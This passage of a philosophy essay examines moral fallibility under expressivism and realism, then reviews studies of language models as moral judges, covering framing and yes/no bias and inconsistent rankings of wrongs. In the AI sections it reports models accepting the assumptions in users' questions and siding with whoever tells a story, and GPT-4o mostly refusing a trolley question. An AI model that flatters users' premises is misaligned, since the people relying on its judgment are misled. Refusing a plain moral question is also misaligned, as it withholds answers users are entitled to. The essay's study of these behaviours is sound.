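Ridge answers Egan with an analogy. I am extremely confident that if I dropped my pen, it would fall. I also admit that it might not, since I haven't completely ruled out that a fairy would hold it up. These claims are consistent, because the first is about what would happen and the second is about what I can't rule out. Similarly, the officer can believe that no improvement *would* change her mind about need while admitting that one *could*.

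Egan's problem then affects only someone who is certain that nothing could change her mind. Ridge thinks such a person is already smug, whatever she believes about metaethics. He is very confident that pleasure is sometimes good as an end, but he can't give zero probability to the view that nothing is good at all, because clever people have argued for it.

Bex-Priestley thinks this doesn't go far enough. The officer doesn't need to be certain that any of her views is stable, only to consider the possibility that one is, perhaps without her knowing it. He argues that if she is an expressivist, she must accept that the view is true if it is stable. No realist would accept this about their own views. He concludes that Egan was right about the immunity, though he doesn't think it is bad. He can still doubt every moral opinion he has, but he can't think that one of his mistakes is beyond his power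 to correct.

He adds that he has never met anyone he believes to be cut off from the truth, so in practice he doesn't think himself special. He also thinks expressivism has an advantage over realism, because an expressivist can answer a sceptic who says that all her moral views might be hopelessly wrong. She can reply that she can't coherently think of herself as a hopeless inquirer.

I don't think this answer is very reassuring. If the slaveholder became an expressivist, he could use the same reasoning to conclude that his belief in slavery is true if it is stable. The officer would reject his conclusion, but she couldn't find a step in his reasoning that she doesn't also rely on. Her immunity therefore gives nobody else a reason to trust her, and it doesn't help her decide whether her standards are good.

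### Degrees of moral doubt

Beddor thinks "I might be mistaken" expresses uncertainty, just as "it might be raining" does, rather than describing what an improved self would think. Suppose the officer is 90% confident that only need should count, and 97% confident on the supposition that her view would survive every improvement. On that same supposition, she is 3% confident that her view is mistaken. Egan said she couldn't have this thought, but it is coherent.

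If a moral belief is an attitude like disapproval, it is hard to say what 97% confidence in it is. The philosopher Michael Smith pointed out that we need two scales. Someone can be sure that ignoring a family's wait is slightly wrong, or only half sure that it is very wrong, and a single strength of disapproval can't represent both how wrong she thinks it is and how sure she is. On Beddor's account, which uses feelings such as blame, how wrong someone thinks an act is depends on how severe the blame would be, and how sure she is depends on how firmly she plans to feel it.

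If this works, an expressivist can admit that she might be fundamentally wrong. But it doesn't tell us what would make her wrong. Gamester (2021) tries to answer that question in *Fallibility without Facts*. He defends a version of Blackburn's idea that a mistaken judgment is one that wouldn't survive improvement, and deals with smugness by allowing that some questions have no determinate answer. The officer and her manager are a plausible example. If both their views about waiting time are reasonable and would survive every improvement, then perhaps neither is mistaken, and she has no advantage over him to be smug about. This wouldn't clear the slaveholder of error unless his outlook is reasonable too.

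### Smugness between people who have to live together

Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, thinks smugness is a vice in conversations between people who disagree and have to share a community. The opposite vice is having no confidence in one's own convictions. He is quite sure that torture is wrong, and doesn't think he should be less sure. To avoid smugness, he thinks he only has to be as willing to change his mind as he expects the other person to be, and that an expressivist can do this as well as anybody else.

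He also doubts that human beings often disagree fundamentally. Even bitter opponents agree about a great deal, and nobody is fully informed or fully rational, so we rarely know that an argument has gone as far as it can. He contrasts human beings with the Others, clever creatures on a distant planet whose morality is alien and perhaps horrible. Asked whether the Others are wrong, he answers: "Not really, they are just very different."

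This is sensible about distant planets, but the slaveholder lives down the road, and the eleven people he owns live on his land and can't treat his morality as a curiosity. Lenman would presumably agree, since he says it is a political tragedy when the people of one community can't agree on terms they could all live with. He explains how to argue with the slaveholder and gives us a reason to keep trying, but he offers less guidance on what we should think of the slaveholder's standards if the arguments fail.

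### What each view can call an improvement

Suppose the arguments fail, and the slaveholder's belief is stable in Ridge's sense. He then has a fever, and when he recovers he finds slavery abhorrent. Nothing he accepted before the fever supports the change.

| View | What it can mean to say that his judgment improved | Could he have suspected, before the fever, that his deepest standards were wrong? |
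|---|---|---|
| Realism | His belief used to be false, and now it is true | Yes |
| Kantian constructivism | He now accepts what reason already required of him | Yes, but careful enough reasoning would have shown him |
| Street's constructivism | Nothing, if none of his other values condemned slavery | No, since only his own values could make them wrong |
| Expressivism | The speaker rejects his old standards and approves of his new ones | Disputed |
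| Relativism | His belief now fits the standards of some group | Yes, if his group's standards differ from his own |
| Error theory | Nothing, though the speaker may be glad of the effects | Yes, but he would have had to think the same of any replacement |

A realist can allow that his own stable moral beliefs might be wrong, but he can only suspect it. A realist slaveholder could say, "Perhaps I am wrong about all this in a way that I could never find out." He could not discover that he *was* wrong about slavery, because if anything persuaded him by his own standards, his belief would not have been stable. So realists and expressivists disagree about whether such an error is possible in one's own case, but on both views the judge cannot find it by correcting himself.

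A realist who grants that the slaveholder could be sincerely, carefully and permanently wrong also has to explain why the same isn't true of her. Joyce doubted moral beliefs because evolution gave them to us, and Lenman describes how Street presses a similar doubt against anyone who thinks that moral truths don't depend on our attitudes.

Reductive realists may be closer to the expressivists than the table suggests. Critics object that reductive realism allows two people who make conflicting moral judgments to both be right, which would make the slaveholder right in his own terms. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, argues that reductive realists can answer this objection by copying expressivists' moves, and that the remaining difference between the two views is unimportant. If so, reductive realists may also face Egan's problem.

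The table supports the second part of the shared-core claim. Realists, Kantians and expressivists can all say that the slaveholder judges better after the fever. Street's constructivist and the error theorist can't, and the relativist can say so only relative to a group that condemns slavery.

All of these people would probably welcome the change. The error theorist may hate cruelty as much as anybody and be delighted that eleven people are free. But she would be equally delighted if the slaveholder had freed them for money and kept his opinions. She is glad of what he did, but nothing she believes implies that he has become a better judge.

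A more promising counterexample is a fact that the judge refuses to take into account. Suppose the slaveholder thinks the grief of the people he owns has no bearing on whether he may sell their children. Every view except the most sweeping error theory can agree that he should have true beliefs about that grief. But by his standards, learning about it would not change his verdict. If it did, the realist might say that he had finally seen what matters, and Street's constructivist would ask which of his values had led him to change it. If none had, the constructivist would have no reason to call the new verdict better than the old one.

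### Who falls outside the core

If Lenman is right that fundamental disagreement is rare, less lies outside the shared core than the slaveholder example suggests. Abolitionists often appealed to principles that slaveholders already professed, such as the brotherhood of Christians. A slaveholder persuaded this way removed an inconsistency in his own views, so his change of mind belongs inside the core.

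The fact that someone hasn't been persuaded yet also doesn't show that his error is fundamental. He may never have met the argument or the person that would have moved him. On Ridge's reading, we would have to rule out every series of steps he might accept to show that the error is fundamental, so an opponent who says "there's no reasoning with him" is usually guessing.

Where a judge's own standards cannot reveal an error, correcting it depends on somebody else's standards. Suppose the council discovers that an officer ranks families by skin colour, and that she still defends this after years of patient argument. The council can dismiss her and justify this by the law and by what it owes the families, but it can't honestly tell her that she would agree if she thought more carefully.

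## The slips of AI judges

If the council dismissed its officer, it could give her files to a language model, a computer program that has learned to write from vast amounts of text. The model would not tire by the thirty-seventh file, and a smell from the drain would not make it harsher. But its verdicts might change if somebody asked it to answer "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", a difference that nobody thinks affects who needs a flat.

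### No to both questions

A judge who wants a couple with a newborn to get the last flat will say yes if we ask whether she approves of giving it to them, and no if we ask whether she opposes it. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave moral dilemmas to language models and people, and found that the models often answered yes to both kinds of question or no to both. The wording affected people far less, and the models' bias persisted when the researchers asked again.

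Huang (2026) points out in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that this result could have several causes. A model that answers "no" to "Do you approve, yes or no?" may reject the proposal, but it may also favour the word "no" or whichever option comes last. Changing "approve" to "oppose" can't show which of these is the cause.

To separate them, Huang put twenty dilemmas to ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 1.35 million separate trials. In each dilemma, one course of action broke a moral rule for the greater good and the other kept the rule. Some models ran in several settings, which differed in how much they reasoned in writing before answering, so there were 23 versions in all. Huang asked about the dilemmas in three main ways:

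1. The model rated how acceptable each course was, from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100. Huang also varied the wording and which end of the scale was the good one, which made 24 forms. The average rating of one course minus that of the other, on a scale from −1 to 1, is the model's stance.
2. The model answered yes or no. Huang varied whether the question used "approve" or "oppose", and whether "yes" or "no" came first.
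3. The model chose between A and B. Huang again varied the question, and also varied which letter stood for agreeing with it and which answer came first.

The third method separates saying "yes" from agreeing. If a model still leans towards agreeing after the effects of letters and positions cancel out, it leans towards whatever the question proposes, whether that is approval or opposition.

To measure a model's pull towards "yes", let *p*₊ be the chance that it favours a course of action when "yes" stands for that course, and *p*₋ the chance when "no" does. The pull is *p*₊ − *p*₋. The model's stance is *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1, because the pull cancels out of the sum. If the chances are 90% and 60%, the pull is 0.30 and the stance is 0.50. The table shows three models with written reasoning turned off.

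| Model | Total pull towards "yes" when it comes first | Part due to the word | Part due to its position | Pull towards agreeing, measured with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | about −0.05 | +0.42 |

A pull of −0.91 is possible only if Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" at least 91% of the time on average, both when Huang asked whether it approved and when Huang asked whether it opposed. Putting "no" first reduces the pull to −0.49, because the preference for the last option then works against the preference for the word. (Huang got fewer usable answers than planned from both Claude models in the table.)

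Luna was 42 percentage points more likely to favour a course when doing so meant agreeing with the question. It would still pass the usual test, because its answers to the two questions nearly always fit together on average. One possible explanation is that a pull towards agreeing and a pull away from the word "yes" cancel out in a yes-or-no question. Huang repeated the measurement with other labels, such as numbers and symbols, and at each of Luna's reasoning settings. The pull towards agreeing appeared all fifteen times. Claude Sonnet 5, another newer model, leaned the same way by 0.26 or 0.32, depending on the setting.

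Written reasoning sometimes helped. It moved Sonnet 4.5's total pull 0.70 closer to zero and, at the highest setting, reduced Luna's pull towards agreeing from 0.42 to 0.22. Luna's improvement would not have shown up in the usual test, whose result barely changed. All 23 versions had at least one pull that was statistically distinguishable from zero. With so many measurements, a few of these could be due to chance, but not pulls as large as 0.70 or 0.42.

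### A steadier stance underneath

The ratings were much steadier than the yes-or-no answers. On the scale from −1 to 1, a model's stance on a dilemma typically varied by about 0.14 between forms of the rating question, while the yes-or-no pulls reached 0.9. Huang also let the models state a decision in their own words and had two other models classify the replies. The two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of them. The stated decisions correlated at about 0.87 with the ratings, and equally well with the yes-or-no answers once the pulls had cancelled out.

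This resembles the linguists' distinction between competence and performance. A man in a hurry who says "the key to the cabinets are" knows enough English to correct himself, and a model that answers "no" to everything may still have a stable view of the dilemma that shows when we ask in a less distorting way. We can also identify the distortion without looking at the verdict, because we know which word came first before we read the answer, and this keeps "performance error" from becoming an excuse.

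Huang found that the format matters most when the model's stance is close to neutral, and describes this with a formula:

*p* = σ((θ ± *m*)/*s*)

Here θ is the stance, *m* is how strongly the format pushes the answers, and *s* is how gradually the answers change as the stance changes. σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose *m* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.3. A model with a weak stance of 0.1 favours the course 73% of the time in one format and 42% in the other, so the format decides which way it usually answers. With a strong stance of 0.9, the figures are 98% and 91%. Similarly, a housing officer's slips do the most harm when choosing between families whose needs are close.

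The formula also shows that a small pull doesn't always mean a model is hard to push. One version of GPT-5.4 was near neutral on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis and still hardly moved, which is good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash also showed a small pull, but it was near neutral on only three dilemmas, and its total was small because two larger pushes in opposite directions largely offset each other.

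These errors are mostly systematic, unlike the ones the officer made when she was tired. When she scored one file on five mornings, her errors cancelled out in the average. If we asked Sonnet 4.5 the same question five times, we would probably get "no" five times. The errors cancel out only if we also change the form of the question. These well-known dilemmas may also have appeared in some models' training data, so those models' stance on unfamiliar cases could be less stable.

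### "He should rob the store"

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 16 models on 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford an operation that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished work at a store that would be easy to rob. The model had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store".

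Across the dilemmas, four small models agreed with "should" statements 24% of the time and with "should not" statements 23% of the time, so they rejected about three-quarters of all statements regardless of what the statements proposed. The American commercial models did better on average, but in the robbery dilemma their apparent support for the crime rose from 40% to 98% when the statement included "not".

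Someone can consistently reject both statements if they think robbery is allowed but not required. Elkins and Chun therefore had people read 198 of the replies, including the models' written reasons, and only one reply took that position. The readers also found that 39 of the 102 replies that seemed to support an action did not support it, and 25 of those opposed it. The models had to choose "agree" or "disagree" before writing any reasons, so some of the instability comes from that first choice.

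Making the models always give their most likely answer did not reduce the effect of wording, which confirms that it isn't random variation. Reasoning before answering cut the effect by more than half for one model, Grok 4.1.

They also tried to replace the human readers with a language model, but this failed because the model never used the categories for hedging and refusal. Huang's classifiers did better, but all their disagreements were about whether a reply had committed to a course of action. A council that used one model to check another should therefore be careful with replies that don't commit.

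### Which wrong is worse

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models rank different kinds of wrong consistently. They showed five models two wrongs at a time, such as a physical injury and a disloyal act, and asked which was worse, whereas a yes-or-no test presents one case at a time. The seven kinds of wrong made 21 pairs, which the researchers repeated at six levels of severity and in both orders. Across the five models, this gave 60 complete sets of choices.

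In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking of the seven wrongs, counting a choice as fitting if the model favoured the higher-ranked wrong at least half the time. Coin tosses would fit a single ranking only about once in 416 attempts, so the choices were not random. But only 8 sets still fitted when the researchers required the model to favour the higher-ranked wrong at least 90% of the time.

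Swapping the order of the two wrongs in each pair changed the ranking in 26 of 30 comparisons, or changed the loops (A worse than B, B worse than C, C worse than A) that prevented a ranking. At one severity level, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in one order and as the second least bad in the other. Differences in severity can't explain this, because both orders used the same wrongs.

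When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all the sets, four of the five models had nearly the same ranking, with physical harm as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier study also put these two at the ends. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the model's ranking in any single set.

This is a warning about Huang's method, which also averages over forms of a question, because an average can look like a settled view that the model never shows. Huang checked for this and found that a single form of the rating question usually put the dilemmas in much the same order as the others. Wasson and colleagues also set a harder test, since a model might have steady views on particular dilemmas but no general ranking of loyalty and fairness, as may be true of many people. They read the models' choices from the first word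 of the answer, with reasoning turned off, so their results may not hold for models that reason first.

### The same quarrel told by somebody else

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used more ordinary cases, 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, all now more than a year old, either blamed the writer, the other person, everyone or no one, or asked for more information. Another model then edited the posts without changing the conflict.

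Small edits, such as removing a sentence or altering the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is within the 4% to 13% that changed when the models judged the same unedited posts again. These figures aren't comparable with the 14% of verdicts that people reversed after a week, because those people judged different cases on a different scale. Rewriting the story from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. Posts in which nobody was to blame were the most likely to get a new verdict.

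When a verdict changes with the viewpoint of the story, it is harder to call the change a slip than when it changes with word order. A careful judge may trust a woman's account of her own quarrel less than a neutral report of it, because she may have left something out. The rewriting also removed the forum's slang, and the models were given instructions to match each format, so viewpoint alone may not explain the change in verdicts. To find out whether the change was a slip, we would have to ask the judge whether it should matter who tells the story, as we did with the people who judged Jim and "you" differently.

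How the researchers set the task mattered even more. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions, or gave the story with no instructions. Only 36% of verdicts were the same under all three. Some of the variation may be classification error, because a model had to sort the free-form answers into categories, and two people who sorted a sample of them agreed on only 66%.

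In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) put 20 of their dilemmas to 132 people as well as to 22 models. They varied the stories by spelling out the benefits of breaking a rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or turning strangers into family. These changes made people more willing to break the rule by about 8, 11 and 12 percentage points respectively. Over a larger set of dilemmas, most models moved by 5 to 15 points, and they tended to respond most to the benefits. So models were about as sensitive as people, but to different things. Many people believe that family matters morally, so these shifts need not be slips for them, and a shift in a model's judgment isn't a slip just because it is large.

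*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) tested whether three small models contradict themselves within one ethical theory. The highest rate of contradiction was 78%, or seven of nine pairs of answers, for duty-based questions about lying to a mother with dementia who has forgotten that her husband is dead. Only two of the 27 pairs about the other three duty-based cases conflicted. The questions also favored different answers, since one stressed the duty to tell the truth and another the duty to protect a vulnerable person. In one example, the researchers counted two answers as conflicting because one based the verdict on motives and consequences and the other on a duty to weigh honesty against harm, which most readers would not call a contradiction.

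### Steadier, but easier to lead

Developers might hope to train these slips away. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight competing arguments about each dilemma and compared them in pairs, and training reinforced the arguments it judged better. The researchers hoped that learning to argue well would improve the model's moral judgment, and they then tested it on new material.

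| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict on hard cases when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Accepted the assumptions in a user's question | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first row shows fewer slips caused by order. The second matters for a council. Suppose a landlord writes, "Since this family has been so difficult, where should they go on the list?" A model that accepts the assumption may rank the family lower, even if its answer stays the same when the options are reordered. The third row shows that the model still often agreed with both sides of a quarrel when each told it in turn, which almost anyone would call inconsistent.

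De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to start from the easiest premise available, which is the one in the question. Huang's formula suggests another partial explanation for the steadier answers, which is that a model can become steadier by becoming more decisive, without becoming less susceptible to the push. For example, if the stance is 0.4 and the push is 0.2, making the model more decisive by lowering *s* from 0.3 to 0.1 shrinks the gap between formats from 22 points to 12.

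The researchers also gave the untrained model four worked examples at the start of each question. It then changed its verdict in only 2.1% of reordered cases and sided with the storyteller less often, but it accepted the user's assumptions 29% of the time.

These results come from one small model and one training run for each method, so they don't show that every kind of training has this side effect. The rise from 5.2% to 7.5% is small, and the model scored itself on that measure, but a rise also appeared when a larger model scored the same replies. The pattern appeared in two variants of the training as well. The steadiness didn't carry over to judging arguments, where the order changed the trained model's preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

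### Whether a model has standards to fall short of

A model can make slips only if it has standards of its own. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn that we can't treat a model's changing verdicts as errors around a correct answer, because there is no agreed correct answer in moral judgment. But a model can still slip by departing from its own settled verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct. Huang's ratings are fairly good evidence that models have settled verdicts on familiar dilemmas. The rankings that reversed with the order are evidence that, on some questions, a model has no settled verdict.

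Being settled isn't enough either. The officer's two-point penalty against one estate was settled, but it wasn't one of her standards because she didn't accept it. Luna's pull towards agreeing is settled too, since it appeared under every set of labels. But it leads Luna to both approve and oppose the same proposal, and no view about who should get a flat can include both, so the pull is an error by any standards Luna could have on the matter. We can't say this about viewpoint, because "trust the storyteller less" is a standard that a judge could hold.

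For viewpoint, we would have to find out what the model accepts, and asking it is even less reliable than asking the officer. If a model has no view about a correction and Luna's average pull applies, it will say yes about 71% of the time, whether we ask if it accepts the correction or if it rejects it. So we would have to ask both questions and mix in invented corrections, as the officer's manager did.

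It is also unclear whether an AI judge's answer comes from the model or from the company's filters around it. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked GPT-4o, "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" It answered yes 30% of the time on 5 March and 14% on 14 March, although the model version and the question were the same. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed the safety filters. If so, the drop may reflect a change in the company's caution rather than in the model's view of the problem.

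On the second date, more than two-thirds of GPT-4o's answers were refusals or gave no clear verdict. When Himmelreich asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it said yes 99% of the time. An act can be permissible without being something we should do, so these answers could be consistent. But it also said yes every time when he described the trolley case in full instead of naming it, which makes it hard to read the original 14% as a moral stance against pulling the lever. Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the request for advice, but the full description apparently kept the words "Should I", so this can't be the whole explanation.

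Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed a model's choice of whom a driverless car should spare. They concluded that earlier claims about which lives models value did not hold up.

A council doesn't have to settle whether the model has standards, because the council can supply its own. If it tells the model that only need should count, it can treat any effect of the order of the options as a mistake by the council's standards, and endorse the correction itself. It could have the model score each file using several forms of the question, and average the scores only after checking that the forms mostly agree. A person should read the files on which they disagree, since those are probably the close cases.

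## Whether AI judges' advantages are mainly freedom from slips

Suppose the council has dealt with the model's habits of wording and now asks what it would gain by using an AI judge. Advocates of AI judges promise several benefits, and the housing officer could accept some more easily than others.

| Claimed advantage | Kind of correction | Would the officer accept it by her own standards? |
|---|---|---|
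| It doesn't get tired or moody | Slip | Yes |
| It reads every page of every file | Slip | Yes |
| It has nothing to gain from the result | Slip, or an inconsistency if her interests sway her all the time | Yes |
| It treats like cases alike | Slip or inconsistency if it evens out her own scores; change of standard if it makes her score as her colleagues do | Yes for her own scores; for her colleagues', only if she thinks officers should agree |
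| It knows more facts | Missing fact | Yes, if she counts the facts as relevant |
| It notices features that matter | Slip or missing fact if she already counts the feature; otherwise a change of standard | Depends on the feature |
| It has better standards | Change of standard | Only if something she already accepts supports them |

Only the first two rows are purely about slips. Most of the others still describe corrections she would accept, so it is safer to say that AI judges mainly offer self-endorsed corrections than that they mainly offer freedom from slips.

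The gain from removing slips is also limited. When people judged the same dilemmas a week apart, they seemed to depart from their usual verdicts about one time in thirteen. If the officer is like them, a perfect copy of her standards would correct about one in thirteen of her verdicts. A model that missed her considered verdict one time in ten would leave her worse off, even though it never got tired. It might miss because it is itself sensitive to wording or because it gives weight to different things.

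### Enforcing a rule that somebody else made

Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, separate moral decisions from "moral compliance", upholding rules that other people have already settled. In one of their examples, a clothing firm has promised not to buy from factories that use forced labour, and an AI checks suppliers' records against that rule without deciding whether forced labour is wrong. The researchers expect the AI to do this more impartially and consistently than staff under pressure from the sales department, an advantage they call "procedural rather than substantive".

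Five studies found that consumers rated AI more positively than human agents as rule enforcers because they thought the AI had no ulterior motives. This shows what consumers believe, not that AI enforces rules better. The software has no bonus to protect, but the firm that bought it has interests of its own. If the firm is afraid of bad news, it can set the threshold for a warning so high that hardly any factory triggers one, and the software will apply that threshold consistently.

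Complying with a rule also takes judgment. Suppose a factory keeps its migrant workers' passports in a safe and says it will return them on request. Someone applying a rule against forced labour has to decide whether this counts, and may need to notice that the safe is in the owner's house or that no worker has ever asked for a passport.

### Finding what matters in a long file

Most tests of models' moral judgment don't require the model to find the morally relevant features of a case. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate language models' moral competence. Almost all of them used cases in which someone had already picked out those features. By the survey's count, only one made the model find them in a raw stream of information.

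*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters. Six models, all now more than a year and a half old, and members of the public were given short moral cases. Both groups had to name the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why they mattered, reach a verdict and say what other information would help. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

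The first experiment used 12 cases from published research. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any task, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five. The second experiment used 12 new cases, with morally loaded words removed and the relevant features hidden among irrelevant details. Three of the six models did significantly worse than the human answers at finding the relevant features, and two of those three also did worse at weighting them. No model differed significantly from the human answers at giving reasons or reaching clear conclusions.

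These differences were fairly small. Kilov and colleagues report them as log-odds, β, where the chance of beating the human answer is *e*^β / (1 + *e*^β). In the first experiment, GPT-4o's β of 0.33 for finding features means it won about 58 comparisons in 100. In the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's β of −0.35 means it won about 41.

The researchers compared the models' answers with the best of several human responses to each case, so a model that lost 59% of the time may still have noticed more than most people would. But a polished style may have won the models some comparisons, as Kilov and colleagues acknowledge. Professional philosophers did no better than the public on any task. Either philosophers are no better at noticing what matters, or the people comparing the answers did not value what the philosophers noticed.

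For the officer, the first experiment is like scoring a case from a one-page summary that lists the damp, the newborn and the notice to leave. The second is closer to scoring from the full file. A model's advantage on the summary helps her little, because whoever wrote it has already found the relevant facts, and that is the step where her inattention does the most harm. The council could test a newer model on its old files by checking whether it finds the pages the officer marked as decisive when she was rested.

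### Right answers and relevant reasons

A model might also find the right page for the wrong reason. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence, using the words differently from Chomsky. In the paper, a model performs well if it produces morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it produces them because of morally relevant considerations. The tired officer's 11 was poor performance by a competent judge. Haas and colleagues worry about the reverse, good performance without competence.

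They name three obstacles to showing that a model is competent:

- **The facsimile problem.** A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. It has probably read the standard test cases along with people's comments on them.
- **Moral multidimensionality.** Many considerations affect a moral decision, and which ones matter depends on the context. Joshua May, one of Haas's co-authors and also Kumar's co-author on debunking arguments, told UAB Reporter (2026) that lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when it protects a surprise party, whereas deceit is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday.
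- **Moral pluralism.** Norms vary between cultures and between areas of life, so one set of right answers won't serve a model that people use all over the world.

The facsimile problem matters even to a council that cares only about scores. Suppose a model trained on old files has learned that hospital letters go with high need. It will score most files correctly but overrate the need of a child whose hospital letter reports a recovery. The council can look for such errors by changing one detail at a time. Changing the date on the form should not affect the score, but changing the letter to report a recovery should. The officer's own standards are enough for this test, because she can say which details ought to matter. They are not enough to support a claim that the model is competent in general, because that would require deciding which considerations are relevant for everybody.

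*MoReBench* (2025) is designed to score moral reasoning without requiring one right verdict. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. Each criterion names something that a good analysis should include or avoid, and has a weight from −3 (critically harmful) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed the criteria for each scenario, and a language model then checked which ones an answer met.

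To test whether the lists of criteria favoured one side of a dilemma, the researchers had experts write good analyses that reached opposite conclusions about the same cases. These scored 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. The lists therefore seem to treat both verdicts fairly, but even an expert's good analysis of about 500 words falls well short of full marks. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, the models averaged 77.5% on the criteria about avoiding harm and only 41.5% on those about logical reasoning.

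Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that this makes the models look worse than they are. Lazar also co-wrote the more pessimistic *Discerning What Matters*. The experts had to list everything a good analysis might contain, while the models had to write an analysis, which nobody would expect to contain everything. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write lists too. Lists by three leading models covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of the experts' points, whereas the same models' analyses had scored only 68% to 72%. The experts also missed more than twice as many of the models' points as the models missed of the experts'. And 44% of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule about how general a criterion should be. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' original scores by 18.4 points on average.

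This is good evidence that the models know which considerations people raise about a dilemma, but weaker evidence about how well they reason with them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, covered 86.2% of the experts' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although its written analyses scored 18 points lower. The lists therefore probably don't measure the skill that separates the two models. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations and organising them into a sound argument are different tasks. The scenarios are also short and already written up as dilemmas, so Kilov and colleagues' finding about buried features still stands.

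A longer list of considerations also would not necessarily make the officer a better judge. If she scored a family by need alone because she thought only need mattered, she would lose marks on a list that included waiting time, even though she had left out nothing by her own standards. A model that shows her thirty considerations corrects her only if she recognises one that she already thinks matters but had overlooked.

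### A judge who ignores sympathy

People disagree about whether noticing less might be an advantage in a judge. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The case came from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

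Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students in the same experiment behaved like GPT-4o, while the federal judges showed the opposite pattern. If each judge decided only one of the four versions, there were about eight judges per version, so the size of the effect among judges is uncertain.

Whether GPT-4o's indifference is an advantage depends on which judge it replaces:

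- One judge thinks that a defendant's charm has no place in an appeal, and would be embarrassed to learn that it had swayed her. For her, the model's indifference removes a slip.
- Another thinks that mercy is part of justice, and that a court which can't feel it will do terrible things correctly. For him, the model imposes a standard that he rejects.
- A third says in her written opinions that only the law counts, but has leaned towards sympathetic defendants for twenty years and privately approves of it. Her stated standards conflict with her settled ones, and she would have to decide which to give up.

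Posner seems to think the third kind is common. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he described a gap between how judges justify their decisions in public and how they actually make them. AI models learn the law from the "official story" in written opinions. If he is right, GPT-4o may follow what judges say more closely than the judges themselves do.

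Precedent is a simpler matter, because most judges would agree that it ought to count. Another experiment from the lecture, about which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute, is also simpler. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. Few judges would defend getting a fact wrong, so this is better evidence that a model can free a court from slips. Posner still doubted that consistency was enough. He asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?", noting that they also apply rules rigidly.

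A *Washington Post* article, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggested that the result showed either human judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom, and that these might be the same thing. If a judge has settled whether an influence ought to count, its effect on her can't be both a lapse and wisdom. But sympathy may be a lapse in one judge on a court and wisdom in another.

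Posner and Saran also tried rewording their instructions to make GPT-4o decide more like the human judges, without success. So the judge who believes in mercy couldn't have made it a suitable assistant by telling it what he believed. Newer models may be easier to instruct, but Snoswell and colleagues found that only 13 of their 69 papers had tested whether models can adopt a different moral outlook on request, while 52 had compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer. Researchers have mostly measured whether models agree with other people, and the officer can't learn from that whether a model can apply her own standards.

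### The model's standards, the user's or the public's

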